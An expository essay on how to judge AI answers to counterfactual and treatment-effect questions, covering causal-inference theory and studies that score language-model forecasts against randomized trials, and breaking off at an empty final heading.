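# Judging answers to counterfactual questions when the counterfactual is never observed

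## What a counterfactual question asks and why its answer is never seen

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Courts ask one when they set damages, doctors ask one about a treatment they withheld, and people can ask one about any action an AI system recommends. The answers are hard to judge because people take only one action in each case, so no one observes the outcome of the alternative. Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, which lets them detect some wrong answers but not others.

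Doctors sometimes treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with corticosteroids. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* describes a program trained on patient records from the AmsterdamUMC database by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions tend to earn a reward. The paper reports that the program's steroid policy was "associated with a lower mortality than the clinician's policy", but it calls the work exploratory and asks for validation on outside data before anyone tries the policy at the bedside. Suppose such a program recommends steroids for a patient who did not get them and died. The recommendation implies that she would have had a better chance with the drug. Her record cannot show whether this is wrong, because it contains only her death without steroids, which is equally consistent with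 the drug saving her and with it doing nothing.

Researchers have tried to work around this problem by comparing patients with one another. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes how Raghu and colleagues assessed a program that chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They plotted estimated hospital mortality against the gap between the program's dose and the doctors' dose, and mortality was lowest when the two doses matched. That is encouraging, but the plot includes only one treatment and one outcome for each patient, and the patients whose doctors agreed with the program may simply have been easier cases.

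### Potential outcomes and the fundamental problem

Statisticians call a single case a unit, which can be a patient, a decision or one run of a program. Each unit has two potential outcomes, written Y(1) for the outcome with the action and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The effect of the action on that unit is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). For the patient who died without steroids, Y(0) is death and Y(1) was never observed.

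In *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, Imbens and Rubin tie a unit to a particular moment, so the same person with a headache on Monday and another on Thursday counts as two units. They also require the alternative action to be definite. In "My headache went away because I took an aspirin", the alternative is clearly not taking one. The alternative is less clear in "She got a good job because she went to college", since without college she might have joined the army or an artists' colony, and her job would have depended on which. The same problem arises if someone asks an AI what would have happened if the doctors had treated a patient "more aggressively". The question must name a drug, a dose and an hour to define a particular outcome that the answer could be right or wrong about.

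Even when a counterfactual question is perfectly definite, nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He stressed the word "observe" because he thought we could still learn about effects, and he described two general ways of doing so, which he called the "scientific" and the "statistical" solution.

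The scientific solution assumes that things stay the same. If I flick a switch and the light comes on, I assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a second ago. I couldn't infer this if the light had been flickering all evening. Holland states two conditions for this kind of inference. The response without the action must not depend on when one measures it, and the earlier measurement must not affect the later one. Alternatively, a laboratory scientist prepares two samples so carefully that she can treat them as interchangeable, exposes only one, and measures the difference. None of these assumptions can be proved, though careful work can make them believable. They fit a patient with sepsis poorly, because her condition changes by the hour, a dose of steroids alters her body before the next measurement, and if she dies after one treatment, doctors cannot try another.

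The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all units, which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), so the two means can be estimated from different units. If a coin toss decides who gets the action, the people who get it are on average like the people who do not, and the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes estimates the average effect.

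Without the coin toss, the comparison can go badly astray. Holland shows how for the simple case in which the action has the same effect T on everybody:

observed difference = T + [mean of Y(0) among the treated − mean of Y(0) among the untreated]

The bracket measures how much the two groups' outcomes would have differed even without the action. Suppose steroids raise every patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but doctors give them to patients whose chance without the drug was already 15 points lower. The hospital's records will then show steroid patients surviving 10 points less often, and a program that learns from those records without correcting for the difference will learn to avoid a drug that works. If the cases of agreement were easier to begin with, they would distort the vasopressor plot in the same way.

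Randomization removes the bracket, but it gives only an average effect. Holland warns that if effects vary a lot between units and we care about one particular unit, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". The average would apply to every unit if the effect were constant. Estimating it separately in subgroups partly tests this assumption, since unequal averages would refute a constant effect, though equal averages would not prove one.

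### Three questions that need different evidence

People often confuse three questions about an action. The first is what will happen on average if every patient gets steroids. This question concerns only the mean of Y(1), so it can be answered without a comparison group, by treating a random sample of all the patients and recording how they fare. The patients whom doctors chose to treat can't replace the random sample, because their average may differ from the average over all patients. The second question is how much better patients do on average with steroids than without. It also involves the mean of Y(0), so it requires a comparison group. The third question is about one patient, as when a widow asks whether her husband would have lived had he been treated differently. She is asking about a unit-level counterfactual, the unobserved potential outcome of one particular unit, which can't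 be observed in any group of other patients.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, according to how they are worded. The lowest rung, association, covers questions about what tends to go with what, such as how often the patients who received steroids survived. Hospital records answer that directly. The middle rung, intervention, covers questions about what would follow if someone set the treatment, including the average outcome under an action and the average difference between two actions. The widow's question is on the top rung, counterfactuals, because it asks about something that did not happen, given what did. Data from a lower rung do not settle a question on a higher one without added assumptions.

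The gap between the upper two rungs is easy to overlook, because the English sentences are so alike. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, takes a pair of questions from the statistician Philip Dawid: "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" and "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" If X = 1 means taking aspirin and Y = 1 means that the headache has gone (Pearl codes the headache the other way round), the two become:

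- Will it help? P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)
- Did it help? P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second expression, usually called the probability of necessity, is the chance that the headache would have stayed without aspirin, given that the person took aspirin and the headache went away. This probability is conditional on the outcome, which gives information about the person. Someone whose headache went away after an aspirin is more likely than the average sufferer to be someone aspirin helps, and also more likely to be someone whose headaches go away on their own. A trial does not distinguish these two kinds of people.

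### The four response types in a 60/40 trial

When an outcome has only two values, success and failure, a unit can respond in only four ways. Imbens and Rubin list them for aspirin: the headache may go away only with the tablet (the person is helped), only without it (hurt), either way (always succeeds), or neither way (never succeeds). We can't tell a person's type from what we observe, because each observation fits two types. For example, a patient who took the tablet and recovered was either helped by it or would have recovered without it.

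Imagine a large randomized trial in which 60% of patients succeed with the action and 40% without it. The average treatment effect is 20 points. It is tempting to conclude that the treatment helps one patient in five. But the patients who succeed with the action are the helped plus those who always succeed, and the patients who succeed without it are the hurt plus those who always succeed. Hence:

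helped + always succeeds = 60%
hurt + always succeeds = 40%

Subtracting one line from the other gives helped − hurt = 20%, and the trial has nothing further to add. It leaves four unknown shares with three equations (the third being that the shares add up to 100%). Here are three populations that would all produce this trial:

| Response type | With the action | Without it | Population A | Population B | Population C |
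|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | success | failure | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Hurt | failure | success | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Always succeeds | success | success | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Never succeeds | failure | failure | 40% | 24% | 0% |

In population A the treatment harms nobody. In population C it harms 40% of patients, and every patient's outcome depends on it. Suppose an AI tells a patient who had the treatment and recovered that she would not have recovered without it. The chance that this is true is the share of patients who were helped by the treatment among those who recover with it. That share is 20 out of 60, or one third, in population A; 36 out of 60, or 60%, in population B; and 100% in population C. Enrolling more patients does not help, because a larger trial only gives more precise estimates of the recovery rates with and without treatment, which are 60% and 40% in all three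 populations. These two rates rule out some mixtures of patient types but leave a wide range.

So the trial can refute an AI that puts the average gain at 35 points, but it can't refute one that correctly puts it at 20 and misjudges, for many patients, whether the treatment saved them.

### Structural causal models and identification

To answer a question about one patient from the trial, we need a model of how outcomes come about. A structural causal model describes this with equations. Each variable is a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution describes how those factors vary from patient to patient. An intervention, such as giving a patient steroids, replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

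For a single action and a single outcome, the model is y = f(x, u), where x is the action, y is the outcome, and u is everything else that might affect y. Pearl points out that once u is fixed, only four functions can link a two-valued x to a two-valued y: y is always 0, y equals x, y is the opposite of x, or y is always 1. These are the same four response types as before, and however complex u is, its only role here is to determine which type a unit belongs to. We can therefore answer the question about the recovered patient by inferring her probable background factors from what happened to her, a step called abduction, and then running the equation with the other action.

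A quantity is identified when every model that fits the data and obeys the stated assumptions gives the same value for it. The trial does not identify the probability of necessity, because populations A, B and C are structural causal models that all fit the trial but give different values. A randomized trial does identify the average treatment effect, and further assumptions can identify more. If we assume that the treatment hurts nobody, an assumption called monotonicity, only population A remains possible and the probability of necessity is one third. That answer depends on the assumption as much as on the trial. Pearl notes that researchers can sometimes detect a false assumption of this kind by comparing experimental data with non-experimental data.

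### Whether the unseen outcome has a value at all

The notation assumes that every unit has two outcomes, one of which is hidden. Dawid (2000) objected to this in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, arguing that by definition we can never observe counterfactual quantities or check the modelling assumptions made about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for questions about the likely effects of an action. A person deciding whether to take aspirin needs to know how probable relief is with and without the tablet, and can then apply ordinary decision theory. Dawid accepted that counterfactuals matter to questions about the causes of something that has already happened, but argued that some ambiguity may remain there even when no statistical uncertainty is left.

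His deeper complaint is about determinism. Dawid and Senn (2023) argue in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that a fixed pair Y(0) and Y(1) makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines its whole future. Even then, they add, it is hard to see how the pair could account for the whims of the person who decides on the treatment, or for events after treatment. And since nobody has the information needed to predict the future with certainty, real predictions have to be probabilities anyway.

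The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* printed Dawid's article with comments from, among others, David Cox, Donald Rubin, James Robins and Sander Greenland, and Pearl. Pearl thought that the charge of metaphysics would apply equally to the laws of physics. Ohm's law, for example, gives the voltage across a resistor had the current been different. No one can run two currents through a resistor at once, yet the law is as testable as anything in physics. He conceded that the pair of potential outcomes looks fatalistic if u is just a person's name, as though she were doomed to respond in one way, but thought it looks natural if u sums up every biological, psychological and other circumstance that could affect the result, including those that arise after the treatment.

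Pearl also argued that a wrong assumption behind the answer to "was it the aspirin?" does no harm unless the answer makes a practical difference, in which case the results of decisions based on it provide a test. He proposed following people through many headaches to see whether those who once recovered after taking aspirin later benefit from it more often than average.

That experiment is less decisive than Pearl suggests. It assumes that people's characteristics stay the same from one headache to the next, an assumption he states and regards as testable in principle. Even if it holds, the later headache is a different unit under Imbens and Rubin's definition. The experiment supports a claim about what sort of person this is, from which one may infer, with more or less confidence, what would have happened last Tuesday. This seems good enough for headaches, but a patient who has died has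 no next episode, so the claim has to rest on other people who resemble her.

A position between the two camps is that the question is meaningful and its answer is a probability. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) traces this position to the original exchange. In their reply defending counterfactuals, Robins and Greenland allowed that a unit might have a probability of success under each action instead of a fixed outcome. Dawid suggested something similar in his own article. Both proposals treat the outcome that occurred and the outcome that did not as statistically independent, given every factor that influences them.

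Beckers illustrates this with a case from Gelman and Mikhaeil. A person must play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet, and must spin the cylinder before firing. Suppose he picks the six-chamber gun and dies. Would he have lived with the other? The sensible answer is "with probability six sevenths". Where the first cylinder stopped gives no information about where the second would have stopped, and Gelman and Mikhaeil hold that this is so whether the spin is truly random or just impossible for anyone to predict.

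Beckers also argues against the objection that a full enough description would always restore a definite answer. Suppose the finest-grained cause of an outcome can take many values, each of which fixes the outcome, and a coarser variable records only whether the cause had one particular value. When it did not, the outcome can still vary. Making the coarse model deterministic would require another variable, and in a causal model any value of one variable must be combinable with any value of another. The added variable would therefore split the one particular value into several, but by hypothesis that value could not be divided further. So a world that is deterministic at the finest level can still need nondeterministic models at coarser levels. A defender of Pearl could answer that the coarse variable was badly chosen, but Beckers replies that nobody has a non-circular criterion for choosing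 well.

In the 60/40 trial, independence implies that a patient who succeeded with the action would have failed without it with probability 1 − 0.4, or 60%, as in population B. This figure holds only if the model already includes every cause of the outcome, which is hard to believe for patients. General health alone will make some people do well on either arm and others badly on both, which raises the shares of "always" and "never" and lowers the figure from 60% towards one third. Beckers accepts that complete models are hard to obtain and expects to find them mainly for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

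In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says of his own work, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me". He also grants that some problems have essentially the same answers with or without counterfactuals, under different interpretations. The dispute still matters for grading an AI, because it changes what counts as a correct reply. If the missing outcome has a definite value, then "she would have lived" is true or false, though no one can find out which. If the outcome is a matter of chance, the best possible reply is a probability, and a flat "she would have lived" overclaims even when it comes from a system that knows every relevant fact about her.

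An effect can also vary within a single unit for reasons other than chance. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, distinguish chance from differences between repeated runs of the same study and from error in measuring the outcome. They find that reasonable definitions of "the effect" can give opposite signs for the same unit in the same randomized trial. Before asking an AI whether a new curriculum helped a certain pupil, an evaluator therefore has to decide whether the question is about the pupil's score that day or her average score over repeated sittings of the test.

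## Scoring AI predictions against randomized trials

A randomized trial identifies the average treatment effect, so evaluators can score an AI's answers to counterfactual questions about averages against the trial's result. But many trial results are already in the text that large language models are trained on, so a model that gives the right effect for a well-known steroid trial may be reproducing the published paper. Evaluators therefore look for trials whose results came out after the model's training data ended.

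### From a trial plan to a score

Researchers commonly register a trial before they run it, by posting a plan that says whom they will enrol, what each group will receive and what they will measure. Suppose a group of hospitals has registered a trial of steroids for sepsis but has not published results. An evaluator turns the plan into a question with a numerical answer, such as by how many percentage points steroids will change the share of patients who die within 28 days. She gives the plan and the question to a model without web access and asks for a forecast and a range. When the results are published, she measures how far the forecast was from the reported figure.

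Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, followed this procedure with economics studies ranging from AI tutoring in Sierra Leone to online buddies for job seekers. She found 39 papers whose results first appeared in 2026 and whose plans, posted in one of two public registries, were detailed enough to forecast from. All but two used some form of randomization. Two language models drafted and checked questions from the plans without seeing the papers, producing 14,103. Of these, 5,307 had a matching number in the papers, and Vivalt could put 3,171 of those on a common scale. She then removed 103 that did not concern treatment effects, 1,549 that did not match the published result closely enough, and 60 about how effects vary with a continuous characteristic. That left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

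This screening removes more than half of the usable questions. Vivalt withheld the forecasts from that step, so nobody could use it to drop questions with inconvenient forecasts.

Her common scale is the standard deviation, which measures how much an outcome varies between people. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a gain of 1.5 points.

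### Subtracting the noise in the reference answer

The published effect is only an estimate, because chance decides which people land in which group. Write τ for the true average effect, τ̂ for the trial's estimate of it, e for the difference between them, and f for the forecast. Then τ̂ = τ + e, and the squared error that the evaluator can measure is

(f − τ̂)² = (f − τ)² − 2(f − τ)e + e²

Over many repetitions of the trial, e would average zero and e² would average the squared standard error, SE², which readers can usually find in the paper or calculate from it. The middle term would also average zero, because the model made its forecast before anyone knew e. Subtracting SE² from the squared forecast error therefore gives, on average, the squared error the evaluator wanted, (f − τ)².

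Suppose the true effect is 0.10, the forecast is 0.15 and the trial's standard error is 0.08. The forecast's squared error against the true effect is 0.0025, but its expected squared error against the trial's estimate is 0.0089. The extra 0.0064 comes from noise in the trial, and even a perfect forecast would have that expected score. Subtracting 0.0064 corrects for the noise on average, but the corrected score for a single question can easily be negative, so only an average over many questions means much.

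The correction subtracts the same amount from the error of every forecaster who answers the same questions, so it changes the ratios between their errors but not their ranking. It also assumes that the forecast is independent of the trial's chance error, e. A model that had memorized the published results would reproduce τ̂ exactly, so its measured error would be zero and its corrected error would be negative. If researchers publish only the estimates that came out large, e no longer averages zero, and the corrected error is still biased.

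### How well current models forecast economics trials

Vivalt tested six models from OpenAI (the GPT series) and Anthropic (Opus and Fable), each only on papers that came out after the model's training cutoff, as stated by the company. The table gives mean squared errors in squared standard deviations. Each paper counts equally, however many questions it contributed. The last column subtracts sampling noise for the questions that had a standard error.

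| Forecaster | January 2026 on (36 papers) | February on (32 papers) | May on (21 papers) | May on, corrected (19 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0398 | 0.0397 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0323 | 0.0328 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0327 | 0.0332 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 0.0323 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Fable 5 | – | 0.0323 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
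| Always predict zero | 0.0856 | 0.0541 | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.0745 | 0.0465 | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |

On the papers from May onwards, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts missed the published effect by a median of 0.053 standard deviations and an average of 0.098. On the school test, these misses would be 0.8 and 1.5 points. They are small, but so are most of the effects, and the two bottom rows take this into account. Always predicting zero gives a corrected error equal to the average squared effect, 0.0383, whose square root is about 0.20 standard deviations. The square root of Astra's corrected error is about 0.12. The model therefore does far better than a forecaster who assumes that nothing works, but its typical miss is still about three fifths the size of a typical effect.

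On the 19 papers in the last column, Astra's uncorrected error was 0.0236, and roughly 39% of that came from noise in the trial results used as reference answers.

Predicting the mean effect found in the other papers gives the benchmark some advantage, because it uses results that nobody had when the forecasts could have been made. All the models still beat it. Vivalt also compared Astra with what a researcher might do by hand, which is to predict a study from earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome. She took an older collection of development studies, left out one paper at a time, and predicted its result from the rest. The error was 0.0949, more than four times Astra's, but effects in that collection were also larger. After she rescaled them to the size of the effects in the May papers, the error fell to 0.0352. Astra's error was still lower, but a gap that large would arise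 by chance about 12% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the published result 80% of the time. For five of the models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, but for GPT-5.1 only 65.3%. Errors tended to be larger when a model gave a wider range, so users can get some idea of which forecasts to distrust from the width.

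The 862 questions from May onwards come from only 21 papers. The number of papers is the better guide to how much evidence there is, because outcomes measured in one trial share its participants, setting and chance errors. Three of the papers supply 611 of the questions, a count inferred from a check in which Vivalt dropped papers whose plans contained pilot results. Without those three, Astra's error was 0.023, against 0.038 for the mean of the other papers, so the finding holds. But 21 papers are too few to rank the newer models, whose errors on them all lie between 0.0213 and 0.0235.

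### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A model may have seen a study's results in training even if the paper came out after the model's cutoff date, because researchers talk about their findings long before publication. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and found them in seminar abstracts, presentation slides, a programme report and media coverage. She excluded a whole paper if any one of its outcomes had leaked. She also prompted the models to report any results they recalled. They flagged none in the 39 papers she kept but some in papers she had already excluded, so this check can detect at least some leaks.

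Her most persuasive test relies on the idea that leaked papers should have suspiciously small forecast errors. She removed the best-forecast papers one after another, up to about half the sample, and recalculated the benchmark each time, and every model still beat it. She could not rule out that some researchers revised their plans after seeing early results, in which case the plans would contain hints about the results.

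The problem is worse in medicine, where results come out gradually through conferences, press releases and financial statements. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, built a recurring contest in forecasting drug trials that uses an automated search to exclude trials with such leaks. Two language models with web access look for any report of each trial's results published before the contest's cutoff date, and the trial is excluded if they find one. A remaining trial is kept only if results appeared after the cutoff and a further web search and a search of medical databases also find no earlier report. The team then checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each, and found early results for one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster that the trial's lead investigator had posted on LinkedIn.

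Wang and colleagues tried to show contamination by testing Claude Opus 4.5 on trials with results from before and after its knowledge cutoff of August 2025. The model had to predict whether each trial would meet its endpoint, meaning a statistically significant success on the outcome the trial was designed to measure. On trials whose results came out after January 2025, some of which its training data might have covered, it beat OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5. On trials with results after August 2025, it did slightly worse than both.

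That pattern fits contamination, but the other models' scores weaken the case. The contest uses balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so giving the same answer every time scores 50% on yes-or-no questions. Opus 4.5 dropped from 80.2% to 57.9% on endpoint questions. GPT-5, which the team did not suspect of contamination, dropped from 77.6% to 58.2%, and o3-mini dropped from 70.2% to 59.5%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the later questions being harder. An evaluator who saw only Opus 4.5's scores could have attributed its whole 22-point drop to memorization.

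On the later endpoint questions, a small neural network trained on facts such as a trial's phase and enrolment scored 67.8%, well above all three language models. But on the more numerous questions about whether the drug would do significantly better than its comparator, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both scored 73.7%, and the neural network scored 67.6%. All three language models date from 2025, so their successors may well do better. A more lasting problem with the questions is that a model can earn marks by recognizing a trial that is too small, because statistical significance depends on how many patients the trial enrolled as well as on how well the drug works.

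### Asking a model to play the participants

Vivalt asked models to predict the effect directly. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 profiles of imaginary Americans, with details such as age, education and party, along with the message or question that real participants had received. They asked it to answer as each person would, then took the difference between the average answers in the treated and untreated conditions as the predicted effect. They did this for 70 preregistered survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

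GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public at the model's training cutoff. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old, so these results probably understate what simulation can do now. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the predictions seriously exaggerated the effects, making them around twice as big as the real ones. Human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article in the German newspaper taz.

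A high correlation is compatible with this because correlation ignores scale. If a model's every prediction is exactly double the true effect, its predictions correlate perfectly with the truth. Yet its error on each effect is f − τ = 2τ − τ = τ, which is as large as the error from always predicting zero, though in the opposite direction. Such a model can identify which of ten messages to test first, but its predictions would need rescaling before they could help decide whether the best message justifies its cost. Vivalt's newer models, which forecast effects directly, show nothing like this doubling. Lines fitted to the forecasts and results of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Astra have slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would be ideal.

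Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the language model's predictions against 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions side by side and together contained 606 effects. The correlations were lower, though still comparable with those of pooled experts. The article in taz describes these studies as involving field experiments, which may partly explain the lower correlations. A survey experiment asks people to read something and answer questions, which is close to what a language model does, but whether people get vaccinated or go to the gym depends on many things that no questionnaire contains.

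Bickley also reports that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts beat either alone. That suggests the two make partly different mistakes.

### Realistic people and wrong effects

Most people who build simulated participants have no trial to compare them with, so they check whether the simulated answers resemble those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) calls this resemblance statistical realism. It can mislead because an effect is a difference between two groups, and an error cancels out only when both groups share it. Suppose real people score 50 without an intervention and 53 with it. If simulated people score 70 and 73, both scores are 20 points too high, but the effect is still correct. If they score 50 and 59, the scores are off by an average of only 3 points, but the effect is 9 points, three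 times the real one.

Li and Ji measured error on individual answers and on average effects in the same simulations. They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none, then reported their beliefs, rated policies and did a task that got trees planted. Three language models simulated each participant from a profile. Their answers differed from the real participants' by 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than those of two regression models, at 23.0 and 23.7. But the language models' estimates of the average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to human answers from this kind of experiment. Still, the comparison shows that two methods can be about equally accurate on individual answers while one has twice the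 error on average effects.

They then imitated a developer who has no treated participants and must choose a prompt by realism alone. Among people in the control group, the prompt that gave the most realistic answers in all three models was one that shows the model the answers of six similar real people. But this prompt increased the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku and the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which made the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Its realism was mixed, so the developer would have had no consistent reason to choose it.

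For three of the interventions, Li and Ji also paraphrased the text that the simulated participants read, removed its persuasive force, or reversed its argument. A model that responds to a message's content should predict smaller or opposite effects for the last two versions. GPT-4o-mini's predictions for beliefs and policy support generally changed in this way. Reversing a message about scientific consensus on climate change lowered the overestimate by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support. The predictions for behaviour showed no such pattern. Their error shifted by −0.4 points when the same message was paraphrased, +3.5 when its persuasive force was removed, and −1.3 when its argument was reversed.

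One likely reason is that the models treat behaviour as if it followed from attitudes. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and the tree-planting task correlated at 0.11. Among the simulated ones, the correlation was 0.39 with the plain prompt and 0.75 with the prompt that told the model to reason from values, even though the values prompt gave the smallest errors on effects. A simulation can therefore estimate an effect fairly accurately while badly misrepresenting how attitudes relate to behaviour, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy for the next intervention. Telling the model to loosen the link between attitude and action improved some estimates of behaviour and worsened others.

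All three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small, cheap and already dated when the paper appeared. Every experiment concerned the climate, including two further ones that showed the same divergence. Larger models may predict the effects much better, but finding out would take a trial, because the argument against inferring accurate effects from realistic answers applies to models of any size.

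### Correcting simulations with human data

If the errors in simulated effects follow a regular pattern, human data can correct them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) shows when this correction is legitimate. An A/B test is a randomized trial in which a company shows different visitors different versions of something. In the paper's simulations of tests from the archive of the media site Upworthy, the raw outputs recovered only 39% of the human effect. In survey experiments, GPT-4's simulated effects were about twice the human ones, so no single scaling factor works for all simulated effects.

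Their remedy is to learn the relation between simulated and human outcomes from an experiment that has both. Let X be a person's characteristics, Y\* the simulated outcome, and μ(X, Y\*) the average human outcome among people with those characteristics and that simulated outcome. The corrected estimate is then

effect = mean of μ(X, Y\*) over the simulated treated group − mean of μ(X, Y\*) over the simulated untreated group

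In the Upworthy data, a flexible version of this correction closed the gap. The correction requires two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know X and Y\*, knowing which version a person saw doesn't help us predict what she did. Suppose two headlines get the same simulated response, but real readers click more on one because of a pun that doesn't affect the model's output. Then surrogacy fails, and no correction based on Y\* can recover the difference. Comparability means that the relation μ is the same for the people it was estimated from and the people it is applied to. Noise in the model's outputs adds error because a single random draw is a poor measure of the model's average response, so Persson and colleagues recommend averaging several draws for each simulated person.

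Past experiments allow partial checks of these assumptions. Persson and colleagues conclude that, for a new intervention, nobody can in general verify them without human outcomes. An A/B test on people doesn't rely on these assumptions because it assigns people to conditions at random.

Developers can also train the model itself on human experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that in studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human responses 36% more closely. This generalization is impressive, but it is a gain in realism, and Li and Ji's results suggest that the error on treatment effects should be reported too.

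### When always guessing "yes" looks like skill

When most questions in a set have the same answer, the simplest way to get a good score is to give that answer every time. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether a language model could pick the winner of a real A/B test from the two versions of a web page. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI evaluations of this kind, though the report is mostly unflattering to the product. The tests came from the case library of an agency that improves websites. The new version had won 257 of the 337 tests with a declared winner, so anyone who always picked it would be right 76% of the time without comparing the pages.

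Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the share of correct answers with the share one would expect if the judge gave the same mix of answers at random:

κ = (share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Dooskin's most instructive case is a set of 33 tests on which the AI judge's votes were unanimous. The new version won 31 of them. The judge picked the old version six times, wrongly each time, and missed both tests that the old version won. It was therefore right on 25 of 33, or 75.8%. Picking the old version for six tests at random would be right 78.0% of the time on average, so kappa is −0.10. Always picking the new version would have scored 93.9%.

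Over 330 tests, kappa was 0.14, slightly better than chance. But 44% of the library's declared winners came from tests with no statistically significant difference, and on the significant ones kappa was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. The judge agreed more with the doubtful labels than with the sound ones, although agreement should be lower if the doubtful labels were just noisy. Dooskin's explanation is that the agency's staff and the model share folk wisdom about what makes a good web page, and the staff rely on it to pick a winner when the data don't show one. Scoring a model against labels that were settled by opinion rewards it for holding the same opinion.

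Dooskin tried to improve the judge by letting it abstain when its votes were divided. Kappa rose to 0.31 among the remaining calls on significant tests, but this was the best result from four thresholds tried on the same data. The company then tried the strictest threshold, a unanimous vote, on 109 new tests. The judge abstained on 76, leaving the 33 tests described above, which did not confirm the idea but were too few to refute it.

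The same caution applies to a widely cited result on field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings. *The AI interviewer* reports that a language model predicted the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which puts the number of experiments at 319, reports that accuracy was lower for studies on gender or outside the West. One cannot tell how much of the 78% reflects skill without knowing how often the most common answer was correct.

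Company announcements deserve still more suspicion. Suppose a firm reports that its system correctly predicted the success of five drug trials. If 70% of comparable trials succeed, a rule that always predicts success would get all five right about 17% of the time. If the firm made twenty predictions and chose which five to announce, the announcement is almost no evidence of the system's skill. A list of all the predictions, dated before the results, would allow readers to score the system properly.

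### Which trials researchers run and report

Randomization protects the comparison inside a trial but doesn't determine which trials are available for scoring predictions. Dooskin cites Kohavi and Thomke's finding that, even at companies with long experience of A/B testing, only 10 to 20% of the changes experts design win. In the agency's library the figure was 76%, partly because agencies like to display their successes. An AI that scores well on the library by predicting improvement will be wrong most of the time at a company where four in five changes don't improve anything.

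Selective reporting can make a less accurate forecast score better. Suppose many teams test a treatment whose true effect is 0.05 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.10. A result is statistically significant only above about 0.20, so if journals publish only significant gains, every published effect is at least four times too large. A model that predicts 0.05 then scores badly, while a model that has learned from earlier exaggerated results and predicts 0.25 scores well. Subtracting the squared standard error does not help, because the published estimates are all too high.

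Registering trials in advance reduces selective publication, because a registered trial is harder to hide, but does not eliminate it. Vivalt could use only studies with public results and only outcomes that the papers reported in a usable form. Few of the published effects in her data are negative. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when plans were longer, so accuracy may be lower for less detailed proposals. Her figures are best read as measuring how well models forecast the published findings of carefully planned studies.

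### From tested actions to untested ones

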